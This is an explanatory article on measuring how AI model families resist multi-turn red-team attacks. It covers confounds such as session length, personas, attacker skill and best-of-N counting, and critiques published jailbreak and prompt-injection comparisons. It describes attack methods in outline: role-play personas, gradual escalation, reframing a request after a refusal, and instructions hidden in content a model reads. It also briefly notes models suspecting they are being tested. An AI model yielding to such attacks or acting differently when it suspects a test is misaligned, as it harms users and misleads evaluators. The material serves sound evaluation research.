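# Designing multi-turn red-team tests that compare AI model families fairly: controlling conversation length, persona and context

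## What is multi-turn red teaming, and how can it mislead about model families?

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it fails. Most commonly, a person or another AI model tries to get a chatbot to do something its developer has prohibited, such as writing a phishing email. Multi-turn red teaming spreads the attempt over a conversation instead of putting everything into one message. Developers do this to their own models before release, and outside groups increasingly do it to several companies' models at once and publish a ranking. Ranking models requires more care than looking for faults, since two models can get different scores simply because the testers held different conversations with them.

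The *target* is the AI model or product under test. The *attacker* is the person or AI model that tries to make it misbehave, and the *goal* is the specific misbehaviour the attacker wants. A *turn* is one user message and the target's reply. A *session* is the whole conversation, and the *history* is everything said earlier in the session that the target can still see. Afterwards a *judge*, also a person or a model, decides whether the target misbehaved. A *model family* is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

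Attackers often play a character, the *user persona*, and sometimes ask the target to play one, the *assigned persona*. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) call the user persona the Actor. Their red team at Microsoft has played scammers and people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. As an example of an assigned persona, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe asking one of Anthropic's early models to take on a malevolent role and getting offensive output. Varying one persona does not vary the other, because the user persona changes what the target can infer about the person asking, while the assigned persona changes the role it answers from.

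The usual summary of a campaign is the *attack success rate*, the share of goals, sessions or attempts that the judge counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found it in 66 of them. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, counts each user message as an attempt in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For one contest, the tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) managed at least one break. Both figures are correct, but neither can be compared with a per-session rate from another source. The rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same replies from two models under one kind of attack and got rates from 1.9% to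 7.7%, where a human annotator had found 4.2% and 5.0%. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker.

Red teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, at first looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues published 38,961 attacks on language models, most of them one to four turns long. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the hacker conference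 DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. By then the term covered so much that Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked what precisely it meant. Gray Swan opened its public contests in September 2024 with chatbots as the targets. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan rebuilt the contests in October 2026 around agents, systems that browse the web and act for a user. Rankings have also multiplied. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranked four companies' models by what it would cost to break their safeguards. On December 1 Artificial Analysis, in *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched an index that partly measures whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

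### Searching and measuring

Most red teaming is a search for failures. One bad reply counts as a finding because it proves that the failure can happen, however often it does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use as a kind of "existence proof". A team that is searching should do whatever works. It can follow a hunch for 60 turns with one model, drop another after three, and change personas halfway through. Treating the models unequally is fine in a search, since a failure is real however unusual the conversation that produced it.

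Measuring means estimating how often a target fails under stated conditions, and a single successful attack is almost useless for that. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who has drawn out one harmful reply may have no idea how likely the same prompt is to produce another. One of their eight lessons is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same material, while red teaming takes more human effort and can find harms that no benchmark covers yet. The same team does measure when a question requires it. To check an image generator for gender stereotypes, the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

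Red-team results can mislead when someone treats the output of a search as a measurement. Suppose a team reports twelve failures in one model family and four in another. If it spent three weeks on the first family, because that one kept producing interesting results, and one week on the second, the counts mostly reflect how the team spent its time. Comparable conditions aren't necessary when a team is only searching for failures, but they are when it ranks families, because a ranking is a measurement even if the team didn't plan to make one. An early workshop paper, *Red Teaming*, concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across systems. That seems too strong, and Chouldechova and colleagues have since set out conditions under which the comparison is sound. The burden of showing that a ranking is sound falls on whoever publishes it.

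### Why turns are not separate tests

Each reply in a 40-turn session depends on the turns before it, so testers cannot make conditions comparable by treating the session as 40 small tests and dividing by the number of turns. This is because a chat model used through a developer's interface keeps no memory from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the calling program has to send the full conversation every time, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. In an example from the documentation for Kimi, a Chinese model family, a user mentions being 27 in one request, and the model has no access to that fact in the next unless the program sends the first exchange again.

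So the model computes every reply afresh from the new message and everything before it. Write $x_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ for the target's reply. The target then draws its reply from the distribution

$$p(y_t \mid x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$$

and its own earlier replies, $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$, are part of what it responds to.

If turns were independent tests with a constant chance of failure, we could calculate the failure rate for long sessions from the rate for short ones. A target that fails in 5% of 5-turn sessions would fail in $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%, of 40-turn sessions, since forty turns are eight blocks of five. The real rate may differ because earlier turns stay in the history and can affect later ones. A firm refusal may make the next refusal more likely, while an attacker can build on a small concession.

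The attacker's prompts can also depend on the target's earlier responses, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes. In one example from *ADVERSA* (2026), an experiment in which one AI model attacked others, a target refused outright in the first round, the attacker responded by reframing the request, and the target then gave way. Two families that receive the same opening line from the same attacker can therefore be in quite different conversations by the third turn, and the tester has to decide whether that divergence is part of what the test should measure.

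The whole session, including its history, is therefore usually the right unit to score. Ganguli and colleagues did this early on, scoring each reply in light of everything before it and using the worst reply's score for the whole conversation.

### When the test creates the gap

A *confound* is a factor that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference between the groups themselves. Session length is an obvious candidate because *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found that attack success rose with the number of turns, and testers rarely end up with exactly the same spread of lengths for every model.

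Take two families, A and B, that are equally easy to break. Each fails in 5% of 5-turn sessions and in 25% of 40-turn sessions. The testers happen to give A mostly short sessions, 80% of the total, and B mostly long ones, with only 20% short. The overall scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 9\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 25\% = 21\%$$

On a leaderboard, B looks more than twice as easy to break, but the whole gap comes from the schedule. More data would not fix this. With a million sessions per family, the scores would settle at 9% and 21% with tiny margins of error, so the ranking would look more trustworthy but be just as wrong. The solution is to compare the families on the same conversation lengths. They tie at both 5 and 40 turns, and both would have scored 15% if each had received half short and half long sessions.

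An imbalance like this can arise by accident. In *ADVERSA*, the attacking model sometimes refused to write its attack, and each refusal used up a turn without testing the target. Refusals took up 3 of the 10 possible attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models, but in a large campaign the same problem would make a family look safer if the attacker refused to attack it more often than the others.

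Differences between attackers can also confound comparisons. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, about 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 of some 300 crowdworkers, and some workers were much better at attacking than others. If the best attackers had been concentrated on one model, that model would have looked weak. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. They also reanalysed the results with statistical controls for very prolific and very effective workers, and the main findings held. They controlled length more loosely, asking for four turns but not enforcing it.

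*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that people attacking defended models over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time, although the reported success rates of automated single-message attacks on the same defences were in single digits. This is strong evidence that the defences were weaker than their published results implied. It is poor evidence about the effect of multiple turns, because the attacks also switched from programs to humans, and we can't tell from the 70% figure how much each change contributed.

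### When the gap belongs to the models

Some differences between families that depend on conversation length are real. Suppose lengthening sessions from 5 turns to 40 raises family C's failure rate from 5% to 10% and family D's from 5% to 40%. Statisticians call this an *interaction* because the effect of one factor (length) depends on another (family). For anyone choosing a model for a product with long conversations, this would be the most useful result.

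A single average hides it, even when the testers treat both families exactly alike:

| Share of 5-turn sessions, same for both families | Family C | Family D | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 80% | 6% | 12% | 6 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 15 |
| 20% | 9% | 33% | 24 |
| 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 |

Within each row, C and D get the same mix, so the comparison is not confounded. Yet the gap ranges from 0 to 30 points depending on the mix the testers chose. A reader who sees only "6% against 12%" will assume that D is about twice as easy to break in general, even though it is no easier to break in short sessions.

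If the mix of short and long sessions also differs between the families, their order can flip. C scores 9% if 20% of its sessions are short, and D scores 6.75% if 95% of its sessions are short. D then ranks as the safer family, although it is not safer than C at any length.

Gaps between model families can also shrink as attackers get more time. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, attackers often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but attackers usually succeeded within about a day. This is one person's recollection of a contest that was not a controlled experiment. If it is roughly right, the gap between the families would have been wide with a ten-minute limit and very small with a one-day limit.

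A protocol for comparing families therefore has to remove confounds and preserve interactions. Running every session at 5 turns removes length as a confound, but it also makes C and D look identical. Testers can avoid both problems by giving every family the same spread of lengths and reporting the rate at each length as well as any average. Personas need the same treatment. If one family faces mostly scammers and the other mostly people in distress, the testers have created a gap between them. If both face the same personas and only one gives way to the distressed users, the difference comes from the model, and the report should show it.

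## What quantity are two model families being compared on?

An attack success rate describes the attacks that testers ran, but a ranking of model families is meant to apply to other attacks too. Chouldechova and colleagues use a drug trial to explain the difference. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those percentages matter because they are evidence about future patients. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients they enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have this flaw.

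Statisticians call the quantity that a study is trying to learn the *estimand*, and the number the study produces the *estimate*. In red teaming the estimate is the observed success rate. Three choices, which the paper together calls a threat model, fix the estimand:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

The success criterion $s$ is a rule that gives a reply 1 if it counts as misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ sets which harmful requests are of interest and how often each comes up. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, may do and may spend. For a target $L$ and one attempt per goal, the estimand is

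$$\alpha(L) = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P); P) = 1\,\right]$$

$\alpha$ is the chance that the target's reply $L(P)$ meets the criterion when a request $P$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and tried once under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. The paper works with single prompts. In a multi-turn test, $L(P)$ becomes the whole session, and its length, the personas and the history are part of $\mathcal{C}$.

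Two success rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim someone wants to make. *Measurement validity* means that each observed rate is a sound measurement of its own estimand. Validity fails if the judge departs from the criterion, or if the goals on the testers' list don't represent the goals they had in mind. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence about safety.

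Running an identical procedure on both models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If one developer has trained its model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing in both models. A valid comparison also doesn't always need an identical procedure. For example, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but one shared definition of toxic speech. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply the requirements for a valid comparison to red teaming that only searches for failures.

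### One attempt against the best of 392

Their main example is a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. In the first, they searched for text to add to each request, then took a single reply. This succeeded on 31% of goals. In the second, they varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They tried 49 settings, took eight replies under each, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 replies. This succeeded on 89% of goals, and the researchers concluded that the second method was more effective.

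The two percentages estimate different things. Setting aside the scoring model, which made only a modest difference, the second method's estimand is the chance that at least one of $K$ replies succeeds:

$$\alpha_K(L) = \Pr(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_K \geq 1)$$

Here $S_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th reply to a randomly drawn request meets the success criterion, and 0 if it doesn't.

If every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same chance $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$,

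$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

So an attack that works once in a hundred tries scores 1% under one counting rule and 98% under the other. That 97-point gap is wider than the 58-point gap between the two methods. The second method may still be better, but these figures can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the first method 392 chances, using the candidate texts from its search.

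They also ran their own experiment, drawing 49 replies to each request at every randomness setting. When they counted one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. When they counted the best of 49, it rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly higher, and repeated tries turn a small chance into a large one. On a different list of 160 requests, simply repeating each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a very random setting succeeded for 83% of them.

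The spread of difficulty across goals also matters when comparing model families. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, they would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The gap is most likely because some attack scenarios are far easier than others, so attackers soon succeed on the easy ones and extra attempts help less.

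*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each harmful request its own success chance, drawn from a beta distribution. It fits the distribution's two parameters, $a$ and $b$, to a small number of attempts per request. With $B$ as the beta function, the expected success rate within $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}@N = 1 - \frac{B(a,\, b+N)}{B(a,\, b)}$$

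Two model families can swap places in a safety ranking as the number of attempts per goal grows. Suppose each attempt against family E has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, whatever the goal. Against family F, every attempt succeeds for 12% of goals and no attempt succeeds for the rest. With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is 10% for E and 12% for F, so E looks slightly safer. With ten attempts, the rate is about 65% for E and still 12% for F, so F looks safer. Both rankings are correct, because one compares success on a single attempt and the other compares success within ten attempts.

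Published comparisons mix these quantities. A table in VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with "OpenAI's model family", but its evidence isn't enough to rank the two families. It lists 200-attempt campaigns as the method for Opus 4.5 and mainly single attempts for the OpenAI models, and it gives a 100-attempt figure only for Opus 4.5. Its one-attempt figures are 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5, but the 89% dates from before OpenAI patched the model.

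### Which goals and which attacks

Even with the attempts matched, the gap between two families depends on the goals tested. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used a fixed judge to score two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on sets of English and Norwegian scenarios. The Qwen models scored 20 to 45 percentage points higher on the English sets than on the Norwegian ones, while the Gemma models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the Norwegian sets. Switching from all-English to all-Norwegian goals would shift the gap by 30 points or more in Gemma's favour. The sets differ in subject as well as language, so language may not be the whole cause. The paper draws no conclusions about which family is safer, because a different judge or set of scenarios would change the scores.

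Testers also have to decide whether they are comparing models on their particular list of goals or on the wider population of goals it represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction for benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed list but not on the wider population, because the estimate for the population has extra uncertainty from which items happened to be chosen. A claim that one family resists fraud requests better is nearly always about the wider population.

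The kind of attack can affect the success rate more than the choice of model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. When the malicious instructions were in content that the model processed, the success rate averaged 3.77%, about 75 times as high. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 3.32% and 2.94% on the indirect tests. The three models therefore differed by at most 0.83 percentage points on indirect attacks, while Sol's rates for the two kinds of attack differed by about 3.7 points.

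### Bare models, products and limits

"Is Claude safer than GPT?" can mean at least three things, and a test that answers one may be useless for the others.

One option is to compare the models themselves. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses the term *bare model* in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* for a standalone model with no outside filter on its prompts or replies. Someone who downloads an open model gets a bare model. It is also the right thing to study to learn how well a developer's training works.

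Testing a deployed product measures something different from testing the model alone. MLCommons grades "AI systems", which may combine models with filters and other moderation, in a separate list from models, and the same model sometimes appears in both lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such combinations are increasingly common. They can also change a score substantially. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 acting in a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Comparing one family's rate without safeguards to another's rate with them would mostly measure the effect of the safeguards.

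A product's system prompt can change its behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and was still working on fixing them in training. Someone testing through the developer interface without that prompt would be testing something different from what the app's users get. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit, found that answers vary with how evaluators access a model, and argues that they should therefore test deployed interfaces. That is the right approach for questions about users' safety, but a poor way to study training, because a good filter can hide the model's weaknesses.

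The remaining meaning is how far an attacker can push each target within a fixed budget of turns, retries, tokens or hours. If $\Pi_B$ is the set of all attack strategies that cost no more than $B$, the estimand is the success rate of the best one:

$$\alpha^{*}_B(L) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_B} \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\pi \text{ succeeds against } L \text{ on } P\right]$$

Here fairness requires equal budgets, and the attacker should be free to send each target different messages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) takes the same approach to capability tests. It says that scoring rules should always be the same, but prompts may differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The document excludes red teaming, but the same reasoning applies. No team can try every strategy, so the best attack it finds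 sets only a lower bound on $\alpha^{*}_B$. A family may look strong only because nobody has found the attack that works against it.

A very large budget can also make the test useless for ranking. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failed attack campaign reveals about a target. If campaigns succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the target is safe. If they succeed 90% of the time against both, it gives none. Testers comparing families therefore need a budget at which some targets resist the attack, or several budgets to show where each family fails. Ranking by the cost of a break, as FAR.AI does, avoids choosing a single budget.

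### One score for several models

Model families contain models of different sizes, prices and ages, so a family has no success rate until someone decides how to combine them. If model $m$ has success rate $\alpha_m$ and weight $w_m$, and the weights add up to 1, the family's score is

$$S = \sum_m w_m \alpha_m$$

The same VentureBeat article shows how much the weights can matter. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. From these three figures one can get four quite different scores for "Claude":

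| Definition of the family's score | Result |
|---|---|
| Restricted model only (Mythos Preview) | 5.9% |
| Plain average of the three models | 29.4% |
| Flagship on general sale only (Opus 4.8) | 31.5% |
| Average weighted by use, assuming 70% Sonnet 4.6 and 30% Opus 4.8 | 44.9% |

A flagship score suits a buyer choosing between developers' best models, provided the testers define "flagship" the same way for every developer. An unweighted average describes a developer's whole range, though the developer can shift it by releasing several small variants of one model. An average weighted by use comes closest to what a typical user encounters, but outsiders usually have to guess the weights. For most published rankings, the safest approach is to name the models compared and give each one's score, and to include a family average only as an addition.

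Conclusions about developers also need more evidence than conclusions about individual models. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) placed Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google in a top tier after running ten safety evaluations per model. But no model differed significantly from the others once the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper argues that the 34-point gap between the highest and lowest scores would become significant with more data. That may be true, but its existing data can't establish the tiers.

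### Equal conditions or real use?

Suppose one company's customers mostly ask quick questions, while another's talk to its chatbot for hours. Testers could give both products the same session lengths and personas, or they could copy how people use each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that tests be comparable across models and resemble actual use, but in this case those goals conflict.

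If different models are tested under equal conditions and their rates differ, the users can't be the reason. But the conditions may be artificial. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Good behaviour on such test prompts doesn't guarantee good behaviour in deployment unless we assume the two are linked.

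OpenAI has the most developed method for estimating how often a model will misbehave in real use. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations, replace the older model's reply with one from a new model, and count how often the new model misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any post-release data. The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that the method clearly beat simpler forecasts for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in the simulations as in real use, which was not the case in conventional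 evaluations.

This is good evidence that real conversations can predict one developer's failure rates. It doesn't yet help anyone compare families, because each developer has records of only its own models' conversations and, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see them. Ordinary conversations are also a poor guide to attacks. Red teams would need records of how real attackers behave, and Kaur knows of no large public collection.

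Even with perfect data, the two approaches would give different answers. Families C and D from the earlier example both fail in 5% of short sessions, but C fails in 10% of long ones and D in 40%. C still had a higher overall failure rate (9%, compared with 6.75% for D) because 80% of its sessions were long, compared with 5% of D's. If those shares reflected real use, the overall rates would correctly measure how often each product fails its own users, and a regulator counting harms might well want them, but they would be misleading as a verdict on the models.

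The gap can be split into a part due to the models and a part due to how people use them. Write $r(\ell)$ for a family's failure rate at length $\ell$ and $w(\ell)$ for the share of its sessions that have that length. Then

$$R_D - R_C = \underbrace{\sum_\ell w_C(\ell)\,[r_D(\ell) - r_C(\ell)]}_{\text{models}} + \underbrace{\sum_\ell [w_D(\ell) - w_C(\ell)]\,r_D(\ell)}_{\text{use}}$$

With C's mix of sessions as the common standard, differences between the models account for +24 points and differences in use for −26.25, which leaves D 2.25 points lower than C. With D's mix as the standard, the two parts are +1.5 and −3.75. Each part keeps its sign, but its size depends heavily on the mix. The same calculation works for personas if $\ell$ stands for a persona, or for a combination of persona and length.

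A model's behavior can also affect how long people use it. For example, people may give up early on a chatbot that refuses firmly, which would partly explain its short sessions. Testing all models at the same conversation length removes this effect, while testing each at the lengths seen in real use keeps it.

Test conditions can be both equal and realistic when the comparison has a particular purpose. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients can estimate who those patients are and how long they will talk, then test every candidate on the same mix of personas and conversation lengths. It doesn't need to consider how each company's existing customers behave. A public ranking serves many readers, so it should explain why it chose its common mix and report rates by length and persona so that the hospital can substitute its own mix.

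## What do published comparisons hold constant, and what do they leave free?

A fair ranking of models depends on the harmful requests and on six conditions of the session: the turn limit, the user persona, the conversation history, the attacker, the target's settings and the judge. Two teams can send the same requests and still run very different tests if these conditions differ. Published comparisons rarely control all six, and some don't report them.

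### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares closed models, which customers can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security. They list 15 models, counting xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with its reasoning mode on, so that it works through a problem before answering, and once with it off. They sent each entry 2,006 single-message attacks, 30,090 in total. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the target's replies.

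Success rates varied more across models for multi-turn attacks (7.89% to 88.30%) than for single messages (2.19% to 64.91%). The models also ranked in a different order under multi-turn attacks. The table shows every entry whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, plus Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
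|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

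The ranking of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reverses most clearly between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Single-turn attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Nova 2 Lite as against Gemini, but multi-turn attacks succeeded about nine times as often against Gemini as against Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested.

Success rates also varied widely within two of the families. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.68% of the time on GPT-5.4, but only 12.18% on its smaller version Mini and 12.61% on Nano. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite were 21 percentage points apart. The five Claude models were closer together, between 11.16% and 16.20%. A plain average gives 18.2% for the four GPT models and 13.4% for the five Claude models, so the gap between the family averages is less than half the spread within the GPT family. GPT-5.4 Mini had a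 lower rate than four of the five Claude models, so the lower Claude average doesn't mean that every Claude model is safer than every GPT model.

The largest difference within a family came from turning reasoning on, which reduced multi-turn success against Grok from 88.30% to 43.47%, a drop of 44.83 points. According to Conley and Chang, the model and the rest of the test were identical, which makes this the best-controlled comparison in the study. The drop is bigger than the 35.58 points that separate Grok with reasoning on from Nova 2 Lite. The study doesn't give the other models' reasoning settings, so differences in those settings may also have affected their results.

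Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Across all the models, role-play and persona adoption had the highest success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the gaps between models can't be explained only by some models facing more role-play attacks. The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of personas, because the persona attacks probably differed from the others in other ways too.

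### What the Cisco figures can support

Conley and Chang call their single-turn and multi-turn tests "paired". Both use the same models, but nothing in the study indicates that they share goals. The single-turn prompts carry labels such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. If the goals differ, the change in success between the tests reflects both the extra turns and the different requests.

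The Nova results suggest that something besides length changed. If each multi-turn session had opened with one of the single-turn prompts and the testers had counted a success at any point, the attacker would have had the same first chance plus several more. The success rate could then have fallen only by luck, but it fell by 26 to 35 points for the three Nova models. The requests, the opening messages or the counting must therefore have differed between the single-turn and multi-turn tests.

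The counting matters for the ranking as well. Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one success could be much higher. If a fraction $r$ of attacks succeed and every conversation contains $k$ attacks, the share of conversations with a success, $c$, must satisfy

$$r \le c \le \min(1,\, kr)$$

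The lower limit applies if the successes are concentrated in the same conversations, and the upper limit if they are spread out. For Nova 2 Lite, with $k = 4.8$, $c$ could be anywhere from 8% to 38%, and for Claude Opus 4.5, from 11% to 54%. Someone who cares whether a determined user eventually succeeds would want this rate, but the published figures can't show which model does better on it.

Some models must also have faced more attacks or conversations than others, because neither 6,986 nor 1,456 divides evenly by 15. The imbalance may be trivial, but it would matter if, for example, conversations with easily broken models tended to end sooner. A success rate per attack would then describe shorter conversations for those models.

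The study's margins of error come from the standard approximation for a proportion,

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of attacks. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model and a rate near 12%, $h$ is about 3 points. Six models, four of them Claude and two GPT, have rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, so their order means very little. The true margins are probably wider still, because attacks in the same conversation are not independent.

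Breaking the results down by subject leaves even less data. Most models faced about five attacks in each content category, so one more success raises a model's score for that category by 20 points. Conley and Chang acknowledge that these scores are too coarse for conclusions about individual models. They are less careful when they recommend holding a new release for review if the success rate of any of the three most successful single-turn techniques rises by more than 3 points. They chose that threshold because it exceeds the largest single-turn margin of error, 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, and each technique accounts for only some of them. With 200 prompts and a 30% success rate, the margin would be 6.4 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be noise.

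Several of the six conditions are missing from the study. It doesn't report a turn limit, identify the attacker or give the settings that control how randomly each model chooses its words. It uses the success labels already in Cisco's data without rechecking them. The team also picked some prompts for their high success rates. If those rates came from tests on particular models, similar models could look weak for that reason alone.

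Conley and Chang describe their design as "comparative rather than causal", which is fair. Under Cisco's procedure, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning gave in to attacks far more often than the Claude models, and the largest gaps are too wide for sampling error to explain. The procedure tested bare models, and its results don't show how much of any gap comes from conversation length, persona or history.

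Cisco's blog post about the study goes further and links the results to the developers' attitudes. It says that models whose attack success rates rose most in conversation tended to come from labs that publicly emphasise capability, and models with smaller gaps from labs that emphasise safety. This is weak evidence, because there are only five developers, two of them represented by one model each. Amazon's three models don't fit the pattern easily, because their rates fell. The post also argues that protection has to come from outside the model, and mentions Cisco's own product for this. That commercial interest is a good reason to want the attacker and judge described in full, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

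### Two leaderboards that keep growing

A one-off study starts to go out of date when developers release new models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, updates its Safety Index as models appear. The index's five tests focus on harms that almost everyone condemns and leave out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

Unlike an attack success rate, the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. This stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything, but it also means that two models with the same score can differ greatly in how easy they are to misuse. For example, if the index were a weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score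 86. A model that refused 90% and answered 78% would also score 86, although it would let through ten times as many harmful requests.

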